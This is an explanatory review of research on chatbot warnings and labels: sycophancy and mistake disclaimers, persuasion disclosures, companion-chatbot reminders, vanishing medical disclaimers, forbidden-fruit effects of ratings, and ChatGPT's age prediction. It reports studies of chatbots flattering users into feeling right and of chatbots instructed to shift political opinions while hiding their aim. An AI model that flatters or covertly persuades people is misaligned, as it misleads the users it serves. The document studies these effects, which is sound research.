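Every participant in the banner experiment talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the results cannot show how much influence a warning would need to undo. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that disapproved of what the user had done. Each of the 800 participants discussed a real conflict with one of the two for eight turns. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about one point (25%) more convinced that they were right and about half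 a point (10%) less willing to repair the conflict.

The published confidence intervals imply effect sizes of roughly 0.6 for people's belief that they were right and 0.25 for their intention to repair. Even on the most favourable reading, a flattery warning would therefore undo about a third of the chatbot's effect on this belief. The shorter warning could have undone more than half of the effect on the intention to repair, although the best estimate is about a quarter.

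One chatbot's criticism, rather than the other's flattery, may explain part of the difference between them. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes one that offers several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Ibrahim and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that sycophantic conversations lower people's satisfaction with real-life interactions.

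Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues comes close to testing a disclosure. They showed 801 people advice about an imagined conflict and told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. People who thought the advice came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower in quality. But as with the banners, their lower opinion of the adviser did not reduce the influence of flattering advice.

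A warning about sycophancy would also have to appear in a large share of conversations about personal life. Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 leading models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When a Reddit community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. People tend to stop noticing warnings that are always there.

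Retraining a chatbot to flatter less has a commercial cost, since participants rated flattering replies 9% to 15% better and were about 13% more inclined to return to the chatbot that gave them. But an honest banner also made people less likely to return, so a company that used labels instead of retraining would still lose some of the appeal of flattery, and its users would get much less protection.

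### Warnings about mistakes

ChatGPT has long displayed the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." in small print. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested this warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three descriptions of patients and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. Students who saw the warning displayed prominently with the explanation changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for students who did not see it.

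The title claims more than the trial can support. The warning could have cut the odds of a changed diagnosis by about half, raised them to two and a half times as high, or done anything in between. That means between about 8% and about 32% of diagnoses changed. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice only half the weight that people give to advice in comparable experiments, so they may already have been too sceptical for a warning to make much difference (a floor effect).

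The design also limits what the trial can show about safety, because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses. A student who took ChatGPT's advice was not making a mistake, so the trial measured whether the warning made students less likely to defer to ChatGPT, not whether it helped them catch errors. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others. That might be a sign of closer thought, but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

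An earlier experiment had results more favourable to warnings. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar, Seo and colleagues gave 419 people 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. A third of the answers were true, a third contained a subtle fabrication and a third contained a blatant one. About half the participants saw a notice with each answer warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

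| Kind of answer | Judged correctly without the warning | Judged correctly with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle falsehood | 25% | 32% |
| Blatant falsehood | 48% | 57% |

The notice did not lower people's ratings of the true answers, which averaged 4.0 out of 5 in both groups. This matters because a warning that made people doubt everything equally would be little use. But people who had seen the notice still missed two-thirds of the subtle falsehoods. They clicked "dislike" on false answers more often, but the notice had no detectable effect on how often they clicked "like" or "share" on them.

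Nahar and colleagues asked every participant to rate the accuracy of all 18 answers, but someone who asks a chatbot about a mortgage is usually trying to get something done. The notice might help that person more, because no survey question prompts them to doubt the answer, or less, because they are paying attention to their task. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it, and ceasing to rely on it, which such studies often treat as one step. Each can happen without the next.

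Their review found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures researchers had tried. In one of the studies it covers, Bo and colleagues gave 400 people a chatbot's advice on logic problems and numerical estimates. A standing disclaimer made people rely less on bad advice in some conditions, but it generally did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. In another, Spearing and colleagues found that a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's trust in AI but did not weaken the influence of particular falsehoods.

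More specific help seems to work better. Cabrera and colleagues found that people caught more errors in three kinds of task when they had a description of where the AI system tended to fail. Kim and colleagues found that links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they made checking easier. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

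Developers often don't know which sentence in an answer is doubtful; if they did, they would have corrected the answer. But a model has some information about its own uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged a model's accuracy better when the wording of its answers matched its internal confidence. A sentence such as "I am unsure of this dose" is also a warning, and it shows the reader what to check.

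### Warnings about persuasion

Two papers from August and September 2026 contain the best evidence that a warning in a chat window can change how the chatbot affects people. In both, researchers instructed a chatbot to shift people's political opinions.

For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. A third saw no notice. Another third saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner during it. The rest saw the same label on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its aim.

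Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 points with the AI label alone, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from zero. It rose by only 6.3 points with the instructions on display. People who had read the instructions thought of more counterarguments and felt less warmly towards the chatbot, but did not become noticeably angrier.

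Nearly 98% of those who saw the label remembered it, so poor visibility can't explain why it failed. It more likely failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Even in the group without a notice, at least 98% knew this, and 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label.

Showing people a chatbot's instructions depends on the honesty of whoever wrote them, and a propagandist is unlikely to reveal them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that a company could show without knowing the instructions. It told people that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the chatbot's effect on people's opinions by 48% on average (plausible range 37% to 60%). Telling people which side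 the chatbot would take had no detectable further effect.

The 48% figure depends partly on the averaging method. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the shift by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. The average shift without a warning was 8.4 points, so the reduction was about 25%. The two calculations can differ because baseline shifts varied greatly between issues and between the two experiments. Either reduction would still be worthwhile for a warning one paragraph long.

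Ibrahim and colleagues' flattery warnings lowered trust but barely reduced the chatbot's influence, while Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced the chatbot's influence but had no detectable effect on trust in generative AI. A company therefore cannot use people's reported trust in a chatbot to judge whether a warning protects them.

One of several possible explanations for the different results draws on a theory of persuasion in which people resist once they recognise that somebody is trying to change their mind. On this theory, people warned about hidden instructions have somebody to resist, but people warned about flattery don't, because the chatbot seems to be on their side.

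A warning's effect may also depend on how hard it is to heed. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued against the participant's opinion unless that opinion was near the middle of the scale, so most people who resisted merely kept a view they already held, while someone who resists a flattering chatbot may have to admit that they treated a friend badly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr offer some evidence against this explanation, since they did not find that their disclosure worked better among people who had initially opposed the policy.

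Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works through the feeling of being understood and cared for, which none of their banners reduced. They cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people who knew it was insincere. Alternatively, people may accept that chatbots flatter users in general but doubt that the flattery affects them. No experiment has tested both kinds of warning in the same conversation, so we don't know which explanation is right.

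The persuasion results come from single conversations in which participants had to complete at least two or three exchanges, and the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards. Both warnings were new to their readers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that their warning might become less effective as people get used to it.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

People who use companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, may become emotionally dependent on them. New York and California now require reminders that such a chatbot is not human, on the theory that people who remember this will become less attached. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, dispute that theory in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots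 may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their case.

Critics' first argument is that people don't need reminders that a chatbot is artificial because they already know. Several studies show this is true of users who feel close to a chatbot. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions, likewise found users who attached emotional significance to a chatbot although they knew it was artificial.

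Reminders that no person is listening might even strengthen a user's attachment to a chatbot. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so will not judge them or gossip about them. Confiding in someone is known to increase closeness, so the reminders could encourage the disclosures that make users dependent.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry most that reminders that a chatbot isn't human could cause distress. An isolated person who finds comfort in a chatbot may feel more alone when told that the comfort comes from a machine. In extreme cases, they fear, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts if the user wishes to join the chatbot in its own reality. In *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo wants researchers to find out which wording and timing would limit dependence without causing distress, rather than calling for an end to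 reminders.

Two experiments support the claim that reminders do little. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any outcome they measured, including whether people felt understood and cared for. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, an AI label made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. However, neither experiment involved a long relationship with a companion chatbot or specifically recruited lonely people.

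The evidence that reminders cause harm is much weaker. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, one participant felt "really sad" about venting to an AI because there seemed to be no one else. This shows that knowing they are talking to an AI can hurt users, but not that a reminder makes the hurt worse, since this participant already knew.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the nearest long trial, tested the use of a companion chatbot, not reminders. It assigned people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion, or to play word games for three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect of the chatbot on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who wanted social connection tended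 to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. Reminders might therefore weaken a companion's effects on users' social lives if they made it seem less human. But the trial did not experimentally vary how human the chatbot seemed, so the link may not be causal.

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned isolated users of companion chatbots to receive reminders or not, and then measured their distress. Until somebody runs one, the warning from Laestadius and Campos-Castillo is a plausible hypothesis about a vulnerable group. The theory behind the reminders has no better support, and the short experiments are evidence against it.

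### The disappearance of medical disclaimers

While researchers were testing disclaimers, chatbots largely stopped including them in answers to medical questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released from 2022 to 2025 on 500 common patient questions. They asked each question three times and counted the answers with a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical advice.

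| Year of the models' release | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The decline is clear, but the yearly averages are rough. The 2022 average comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of answers and accounted for most of that year's average, so many other models had nearly stopped giving them by then. Disclaimer rates also varied by subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer can be dangerous.

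Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of their data. One of the four 2025 models they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, still gave disclaimers on 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. A simple average of the four models would be closer to 10%.

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and larger audit that covers only mental health. The researchers collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about 19 cases, including depression, insomnia and grief. They wrote each case three times, as if a clinician, a caregiver or the patient were asking. Many models answered clinicians as if in a professional consultation but gave caregivers and patients simpler, more hedged advice, so models still show some caution. Both studies queried the models through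 programming interfaces, so they would have missed any disclaimer that an app adds below the chat.

A chatbot can also advise the user to consult a professional, which Flathers and colleagues recorded separately from disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues excluded such advice from their count because it doesn't state the model's own limits. It may still be more useful than a disclaimer, because it gives the user something to do, and nearly everyone already knows that a chatbot isn't a doctor. Neither study followed real patients to see whether they consulted a professional.

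The disclaimers may have disappeared for commercial reasons. In an interview for O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT suggests that companies competing for users may want to seem more trustworthy. Chatbot Arena's voters also preferred ordinary answers to ones with a disclaimer about the model's limits, so training on such preferences could have removed the disclaimers gradually, without anyone explicitly deciding to. The models' growing skill may be another reason, since Sharma and colleagues found fewer disclaimers among the models that read medical images more accurately.

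Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers back in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the question. The experiments give little support for putting one on every answer, because general warnings of that kind have had the least effect. Adapting them to the question is more promising. If a chatbot usually answers without a caution but tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, that person has a reason to treat the warning as new information.

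## Do restrictive ratings make content more attractive?

Most of the warnings researchers have tested in chat windows had too little effect. A warning or rating could even make people want what it was meant to keep them from. A teenager who would never open a setting called "fiction preferences" might look for one called "adults only".

### Forbidden fruit and tainted fruit

Restrictive ratings may make content more attractive, which psychologists call the forbidden-fruit effect. The rival "tainted fruit" theory predicts that a label makes people want a product less because it might harm them. *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption* (Bushman, 1998) points out that both theories predict a stronger effect when the warning comes from an authority. A warning from the US Surgeon General makes the danger seem more real, but it also adds pressure to obey, which could make the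 product more tempting.

The forbidden-fruit prediction rests mainly on reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that one feels is being taken away. People can restore the freedom by doing the forbidden thing. Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966, and the review *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (2015) still lists many unresolved issues. *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012) illustrates reactance with an experiment in which Simmons told students that one of nine rock albums had been declared legally obscene in Great Britain. The students ranked that album higher than a control group did. The prediction also draws on commodity theory, which holds that people value things more when those things are unavailable or hard to get.

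Another, simpler explanation is that labels help people find content they already like. A "violence" label, for example, is useful to someone who likes violent games. *Forbidden or Promising Fruit* (Decock and Van Looy, 2011) calls this the promising-fruit effect. In principle, it can be distinguished from reactance. An "18+" symbol doesn't restrict adults, so if reactance is the cause, the symbol should attract only minors, and attract them more than a symbol that only describes the content. If labels attract people by telling them what a game contains, a description should work just as well, and adults should respond too.

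### Experiments that found an attraction

The best-known experiments are Brad Bushman and Angela Stack's, from 1996. College students read one-paragraph descriptions of invented television films, some of which had labels. Wren summarises the three results in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*. Warnings raised interest in violent films, especially when they came from the Surgeon General. The effect was strongest among students who scored high on a questionnaire about resisting instructions. A label stating only that the film contained some violence raised interest less than one that also advised "viewer discretion".

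Ten years later Bushman made the same comparison with 900 people aged 9 to 77. A warning made violent programmes more attractive than an information label or no label did. He put no labels on non-violent programmes, as Decock and Van Looy note, so the experiment can't show whether a warning would make those more attractive too.

In a study published in 2009, Marije Nije Bijvank and colleagues tested how the symbols on European video games affect children's interest in playing them. They gave 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 17 short descriptions of twelve invented games, half of them violent, with an age or content symbol underneath. The stricter the age symbol, the more the children wanted to play. HealthDay's *Infant Television Time Not Linked to Cognition at Age 3*, which also covers the game study, reports that violence symbols raised interest too, particularly among boys. According to a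 Reuters report carried by Fox News, the violence symbols appealed most to children who tend to do the opposite of what they are told.

In 2003, Bushman and Joanne Cantor combined the earlier research on television, films, games and music in a meta-analysis. They found that restrictive ratings put off children younger than 8. By about age 11, the ratings made content slightly more attractive, and this effect grew until about age 22 and then declined. The average effect was .25 for males and almost zero (.003) for females.

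Gosselt and colleagues quote these averages without naming the measure. If .25 is a standardised difference (*d*), a boy who saw a restrictive rating would be keener on the content than a boy who didn't in about 57 of 100 random pairings, compared with 50 if ratings made no difference. If it is a correlation, the figure would be about 64. Decock and Van Looy describe the overall effect as small, which fits a standardised difference better.

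The averages also hide disagreements between studies. The Dutch experiment found that strict labels attracted even children aged 7 and 8, while the meta-analysis found that labels stop deterring children at about that age. *Gender differences in pre-adolescent reactance to age-categorized television advisory labels* (Sneegas and Plank, 1998) does match the meta-analysis on the difference between the sexes. Among 203 American pupils in the fourth and fifth grades, girls were more likely to prefer programmes rated for their age, and boys were more likely than girls to prefer programmes rated for older viewers. But the pupils were poor at telling the rating codes apart, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to the codes.

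### Experiments with real covers

Gosselt and colleagues showed 657 Dutch pupils, aged 9 to 11 or 13 to 15, the covers of real DVDs or games. Covers are closer to what people see when choosing a game than a paragraph of text with a warning in capitals below it. The researchers picked titles that few pupils knew and that could plausibly carry several different ratings. They randomly assigned each pupil covers with an age symbol (all ages, 12 or 16) or none, and with or without symbols for violence, sex and bad language. All the symbols had their normal size and position.

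The age symbols made no difference to the covers' appeal. On a ten-point scale, appeal averaged 6.00 without an age symbol, 6.02 when the symbol showed that the pupil was old enough and 6.01 when it showed that the pupil was too young. Content symbols lowered the appeal among the younger pupils, from 6.45 to 6.12, and had no detectable effect on the older ones. Even the 270 pupils who scored relatively high on both reactance and thrill-seeking showed no attraction to either kind of symbol.

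This is good evidence against a strong forbidden-fruit effect, but weaker evidence against a small one. About 160 pupils saw no age symbol and about 240 saw one that marked them as too young. Groups of that size give a margin of error of roughly 0.2 standard deviations either way. The average effect for children and adolescents in the meta-analysis was .21. If that is a standardised difference, the Dutch data only just exclude it.

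An older American experiment had a similar result. In 1992 Peter Christenson showed 145 children aged 11 to 15 the covers of a hard rock album and a pop album, with or without the "Explicit Lyrics" sticker that record companies used. The children liked the albums less and were less interested in buying them when the covers had the sticker.

Gosselt and colleagues suspect that earlier experiments produced the forbidden-fruit effect by combining brief descriptions with exaggerated labels. If people know only a one-paragraph description of a film, an exaggerated warning is a large part of the information they have about it. The table shows the materials.

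| Experiment | What people saw of the product | How the label appeared | Did it add appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons, 1992 | A list of album titles | A sentence calling one album legally obscene | Yes |
| Christenson, 1992 | Album covers | The usual sticker | No, it reduced it |
| Bushman and Stack, 1996 | One paragraph | Capitals between asterisks | Yes |
| Bushman, 2006 | One paragraph | Bold capitals between asterisks | Yes |
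| Nije Bijvank and colleagues, 2009 | One paragraph | The usual symbols | Yes |
| Decock and Van Looy, 2011 | Convincing mock covers | Mostly the usual symbols, on the front | Yes for minors, no for adults |
| Gosselt and colleagues, 2012 | Real covers, front and back | The usual symbols | No |

The pattern supports them, with two complications. Nije Bijvank and colleagues used ordinary symbols in their experiment, so the effect doesn't require an exaggerated label, although it may require a description with little detail. Decock and Van Looy also found an attraction effect with covers that looked real.

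Their experiment is the main reason not to dismiss the older results. It had 41 participants, 20 of them aged 12 to 17, who each made 240 choices between pairs of game covers. There were only six covers, each shown with an 18+ symbol, a violence symbol, an invented skull-and-bones symbol or no symbol. Each version of a cover appeared in 20 pairs, and on average minors chose a labelled version in only about 1.4 more pairs than an unlabelled one. The picture mattered far more. On average, participants chose a dark, threatening cover in about eight more pairs than a childish one.

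Anyone who sees the same six pictures for the fortieth time, with only the symbol changing, will start to notice the symbol. But in the Dutch experiment with real covers, each pupil saw the six test covers with the same set of symbols and never had to compare a labelled version with an unlabelled one. This difference could explain the conflicting results just as well as the quality of the covers could. None of these experiments varied the detail in the descriptions separately from the prominence of the label, so it is plausible but unproven that thin materials explain the results.

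Decock and Van Looy's results also do not fully fit either theory. Labels had no effect on adults, which fits reactance but not promising fruit. But the violence symbol attracted minors about as much as the 18+ symbol did, even though only the 18+ symbol restricts anyone. Bushman's information labels also only described the content, yet they did not attract viewers. This difference may arise because teenagers read an official violence symbol, but not a plain sentence about the content, as another way of being told that they are too young.

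### What people want and what they choose

All these experiments asked people what they would like to watch, play or buy, but people can act differently from what they say, as Bushman showed in a 1998 experiment with cream cheese. He offered 360 students full-fat, reduced-fat and fat-free cream cheese. A third saw no label, a third saw only the percentage of calories from fat, and a third saw that percentage and a warning from the Surgeon General about heart disease.

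Students who saw the warning wanted the full-fat cheese about as much as those who saw no label. Those who saw only the percentage wanted it less, although the difference between the two labels was not quite statistically significant. But when the students had to pick a cheese to eat, both labels moved them towards the lower-fat versions by nearly the same amount (*d* = 0.24 for the warning and 0.22 for the percentage).

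Bushman concluded that the warning made people want the fatty cheese more, but this was true only compared with the information label, not compared with no label. The more useful result is that a warning can change what people choose without changing how much they want the fatty cheese. This is easy with cream cheese because the substitute is nearly as good and everyone already believes that fat is bad for the heart, but people find it easier to believe that violent films affect only others.

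Data on real audiences also show little sign of a forbidden-fruit effect. In *Marketing Violence*, Hamilton (1994) analysed 2,295 films that American networks showed in prime time between 1987 and 1993, 44 of which advised viewer discretion. Films with this advice drew fewer viewers aged 2 to 11, after controlling for other influences on audience size. Hamilton attributes this to parents. If he is right, the advice worked by influencing parents rather than the children it was meant to protect, which a chatbot warning cannot do if only the user sees it.

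*The antecedents and consequences of restrictive age-based ratings* (Leenders and Eliashberg, 2011) compared films' box-office takings in nine countries. Restrictive ratings were associated with lower takings on the opening weekend but had no significant relationship with total takings. A rating that keeps younger people out should reduce a film's sales, so a forbidden-fruit effect among everyone else might be offsetting the loss. Takings alone can't establish this, because films with strict ratings differ from family films in many other ways, and a non-significant result doesn't rule out a small effect on total takings.

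More recent work deals less with whether labels attract people than with how people use or resist restrictions. *Evidence that digital game players neglect age classification systems* (Hollett, Tomkinson and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 210 players, most of them Australian. More than 70% never used the national ratings to choose a game, so the ratings neither attracted nor deterred them. Many adults called the ratings irrelevant to themselves, though some used them to avoid violence or nudity, and people who bought games for children took much more notice of them. The researchers recruited through their own networks, so the percentages may not hold for players in general.

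Restrictions from parents may provoke more resistance than rating symbols on a box. *Restrictive mediation and unintended effects* (2015) found that parents' restrictions on American adolescents were linked to liking the restricted content and watching it with friends, entirely through reactance. The link need not be causal, since parents may set more rules for children who already seek out such content. Victoria Bridgland, who led the diary study of trigger warnings, also sees a forbidden-fruit effect in her results, according to Futurism's *Trigger Warning Have a Weird Effect on People, New Paper Finds*. Ordinary curiosity would explain people's behaviour in that study just as well.

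### Wording a chatbot's opt-in screen

An opt-in screen for explicit fiction resembles the early experiments more than it resembles a DVD cover. It typically shows a name, a sentence or two of description and a switch. Users have no picture or plot to judge by because the chatbot hasn't written anything yet. If sparse descriptions and prominent labels produce the forbidden-fruit effect, it may be more likely in a chatbot's settings than with DVDs in a shop, where the evidence is more reassuring.

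A company can reduce the risk by describing the content and leaving out the advice. "Stories in this mode can include explicit sex" gives adults the information they need to decide. It tells them more than "Warning: mature users only, discretion advised" and sounds less like a dare. Leaving out the advice probably loses little protection, since Bushman's information label changed what people ate about as much as his warning did. The company still has to state an age limit somewhere, but it can do so as a condition of access, without urging anyone to stay away.

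This advice applies to risks that people already understand, and Bushman limits his own conclusion to those. An adult who turns on explicit fiction knows what sex is, but someone who turns on a romantic companion may not know that users can become dependent on one. The screen for a romantic companion should therefore mention the risk of dependence as well as "romantic role-play", because that risk is the fact most likely to change the person's decision.

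The wording matters most for people the screen is meant to keep out. In the meta-analysis, the attraction was found mainly among boys and young men, and in Decock and Van Looy's small sample, only among minors. The wording is unlikely to make explicit fiction much more tempting to a forty-year-old. A company that can identify minors could hide the setting from them, which would do more than any change of wording.

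Nobody appears to have tested whether an adult setting or a warning makes a chatbot's content more attractive, but researchers have measured reactance to chatbots in other situations. In one online experiment with 158 people, participants felt less angry, and felt their freedom was less threatened, when a chatbot gave feedback politely than when it was direct. This suggests that tone matters when a chatbot tells people how to behave, although the experiment did not involve refusals of forbidden content.

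Both theories imply that a refusal should make content more tempting than a label does, because it removes the freedom to see the content and makes it as scarce as possible. If so, replacing a refusal with a plain description might make the content less tempting. The existing studies of refusals can't confirm this. Zheng and colleagues found that people dislike being refused, but people who don't get what they ask for will be dissatisfied with or without reactance. To show reactance, a study would need to find that people want the content more after the refusal than before it, and try harder to get it by rewording the request or turning to another chatbot.

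## Can an age gate tell adults from minors?

Hiding an adult setting from teenagers protects them better than careful wording does, but the company first has to know which users are teenagers. It can ask users their age, infer it from their behaviour, estimate it from their face, or check an identity document. Every method is sometimes wrong, and the methods that are harder to fool tend to require more personal information.

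### Four ways to check an age

The simplest check is to ask for a date of birth when someone opens an account. This requires little personal information, but a child who wants access can pass by typing an earlier year. Most mistakes will be minors classed as adults, since few adults have a reason to pose as minors. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people who use the companion chatbot service Character.AI, notes how easily they could sign up with a false age.

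Age prediction uses a person's behaviour to estimate whether they are a minor. Typically, a company trains a model on accounts whose owners' ages it already knows, and the model learns which habits are more common among minors. It then gives each account a probability of belonging to a minor, and the company restricts accounts above a chosen threshold. The model misclassifies some adults and some minors. For example, a teacher who spends her evenings on school algebra may look like a pupil, and a seventeen-year-old with an office job may look like an adult. Users don't have to hand over anything new, but the company has to keep analysing how they behave, and many users won't notice the analysis.

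In facial age estimation, the user takes a live selfie, and software estimates their age and compares it with a threshold, without needing to identify them. Accuracy is usually measured by mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and real age. If the software estimates 19 for a 17-year-old and 20 for a 24-year-old, the errors are two and four years, so the mean absolute error is three years.

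The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age-estimation software from developers anywhere in the world. In 2014, the most accurate software it examined had a mean error of 4.3 years and came within five years of the true age for 67% of people. The software has improved since then. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in NIST's February 2026 update, one new algorithm had a mean error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest of any entry for that group. NIST reports errors separately by age, sex and region of birth because software that does well on one group may do worse on another.

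An error of two or three years makes it hard to tell 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds. Shops that sell alcohol have the same problem, and some ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. Software can use the same margin, which NIST calls a challenge age. With a challenge age of 25, a 17-year-old passes only if the software overestimates their age by at least eight years. Even so, in the first round of tests in 2024, the rate at which software wrongly passed people ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% on one set of photographs, depending on the supplier, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. The margin also inconveniences young adults, because accurate software will estimate that most 19- and 20-year-olds are under 25, and they will have to prove their age some other way.

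A document check can establish an exact age. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, and the service reads the date of birth and may compare the picture with a live selfie. Mistakes arise when a teenager uses a forged or borrowed document, or when an adult has no suitable one. This method intrudes most on privacy, because it connects a person's legal identity to an account in which they may have discussed their health or sex life. Stored documents also attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age.

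### How ChatGPT's age prediction works

ChatGPT combines all four methods. OpenAI began introducing age prediction on 20 January 2026, in addition to the age users state when they sign up. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long an account has existed, when the user is usually active, how usage changes over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics people talk about. OpenAI hasn't said how much weight each signal gets.

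If the system estimates that an account may belong to a minor, ChatGPT limits only graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent role-play, and material that promotes extreme dieting. OpenAI says it applies these limits by default when it has too little information or isn't confident about someone's age. The prediction can also change, so the limits may start to apply to an adult who has used the full version for months.

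An adult in that position gets an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. Persona deletes them within seven days, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but not the selfie or document. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops running age prediction on the account.

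This arrangement spares most adults a document check. But an adult whom the system mistakes for a minor has to choose between using a restricted chatbot and giving a selfie or passport to a company they may never have heard of. Verification also exempts some users from further age prediction, which is itself intrusive.

### How many minors would pass?

OpenAI has not published an error rate for the system. The best-known figure comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report about the company's plans for an adult mode. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises the report, which found that the system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If the error rate applied to all of them, the number treated as adults would be:

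0.12 × 100 million = 12 million

That is a rough estimate of how many minors could pass the gate. To read erotica, they would still have to want it and turn it on. The rate may also have changed since, and the reports don't include OpenAI's method for measuring it. If the company tested the system only on minors who had lied about their age, for example, the 12% would not apply to minors who gave their true age, whom ChatGPT restricts anyway.

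Another press report put the system's overall error rate at about 10%, which sounds similar but could mean something very different. The overall rate counts both adults mistaken for minors and minors mistaken for adults, and adults are by far the larger group. Suppose ChatGPT has 900 million adult users and 100 million minors. A system that classed every user as an adult would be wrong about only 10% of them, but it would let every minor through. Judging an age gate therefore requires knowing the error rate for each group.

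Lowering one of the two rates also tends to raise the other. A company can restrict an account only when the model gives a fairly high probability that it belongs to a minor, or it can do so even when that probability is low. The table shows how this might work for the same 900 million adults and 100 million minors. The percentages are invented, except for the reported 12% in the middle row.

| ChatGPT restricts an account if the chance that it belongs to a minor is at least | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
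|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% (20 million) | 2% (18 million) |
| 50% | 12% (12 million) | 5% (45 million) |
| 20% | 4% (4 million) | 15% (135 million) |

Moving from the middle row to the strictest threshold would restrict another 8 million minors but also another 90 million adults, or about 11 adults for each additional minor. At the strictest threshold, the company would restrict 231 million people, 58% of them adults. Better software would improve both columns, but because adults greatly outnumber minors, even a low error rate among adults would affect many people.

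The right to appeal makes a strict threshold easier to defend, since an adult mistaken for a minor can correct the error in a few minutes. But each appeal requires a selfie or a document, so making the least intrusive method stricter sends more people to the most intrusive ones. Some adults won't bother to appeal, or won't want to explain to anyone why they need the unrestricted version. Minors can appeal too, and a sixteen-year-old who looks twenty may get through with a selfie.

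A company can also require stronger proof of age for some subjects than for others. It would make sense to demand more for an explicit story than for frank information about contraception or self-harm, because an adult wrongly refused the story loses some enjoyment, while one refused the information could be seriously harmed.

### A test of the gate

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested whether ChatGPT would notice a teenager posing as an adult. Its testers opened several accounts with a stated age of 19, then acted much younger. Over seven days, during and after school hours, they sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations, summer camp and middle-school homework. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13.

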